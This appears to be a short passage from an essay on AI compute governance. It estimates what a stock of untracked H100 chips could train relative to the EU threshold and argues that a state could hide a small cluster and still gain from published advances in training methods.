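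Sceptics can start from the same figures. A million missing H100s could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, about 300 times the EU's threshold. One state is unlikely to hold all of them. It is also unlikely that a state could run them together unnoticed, since they would draw more than a gigawatt. But 1 percent of them would make a 10,000-chip cluster, which a state might well be able to hide.

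A fixed stock of hidden chips also becomes more useful as training methods improve. Tracking new chips would prevent a state from enlarging its hidden cluster, but the state could still benefit from improvements that researchers elsewhere published.
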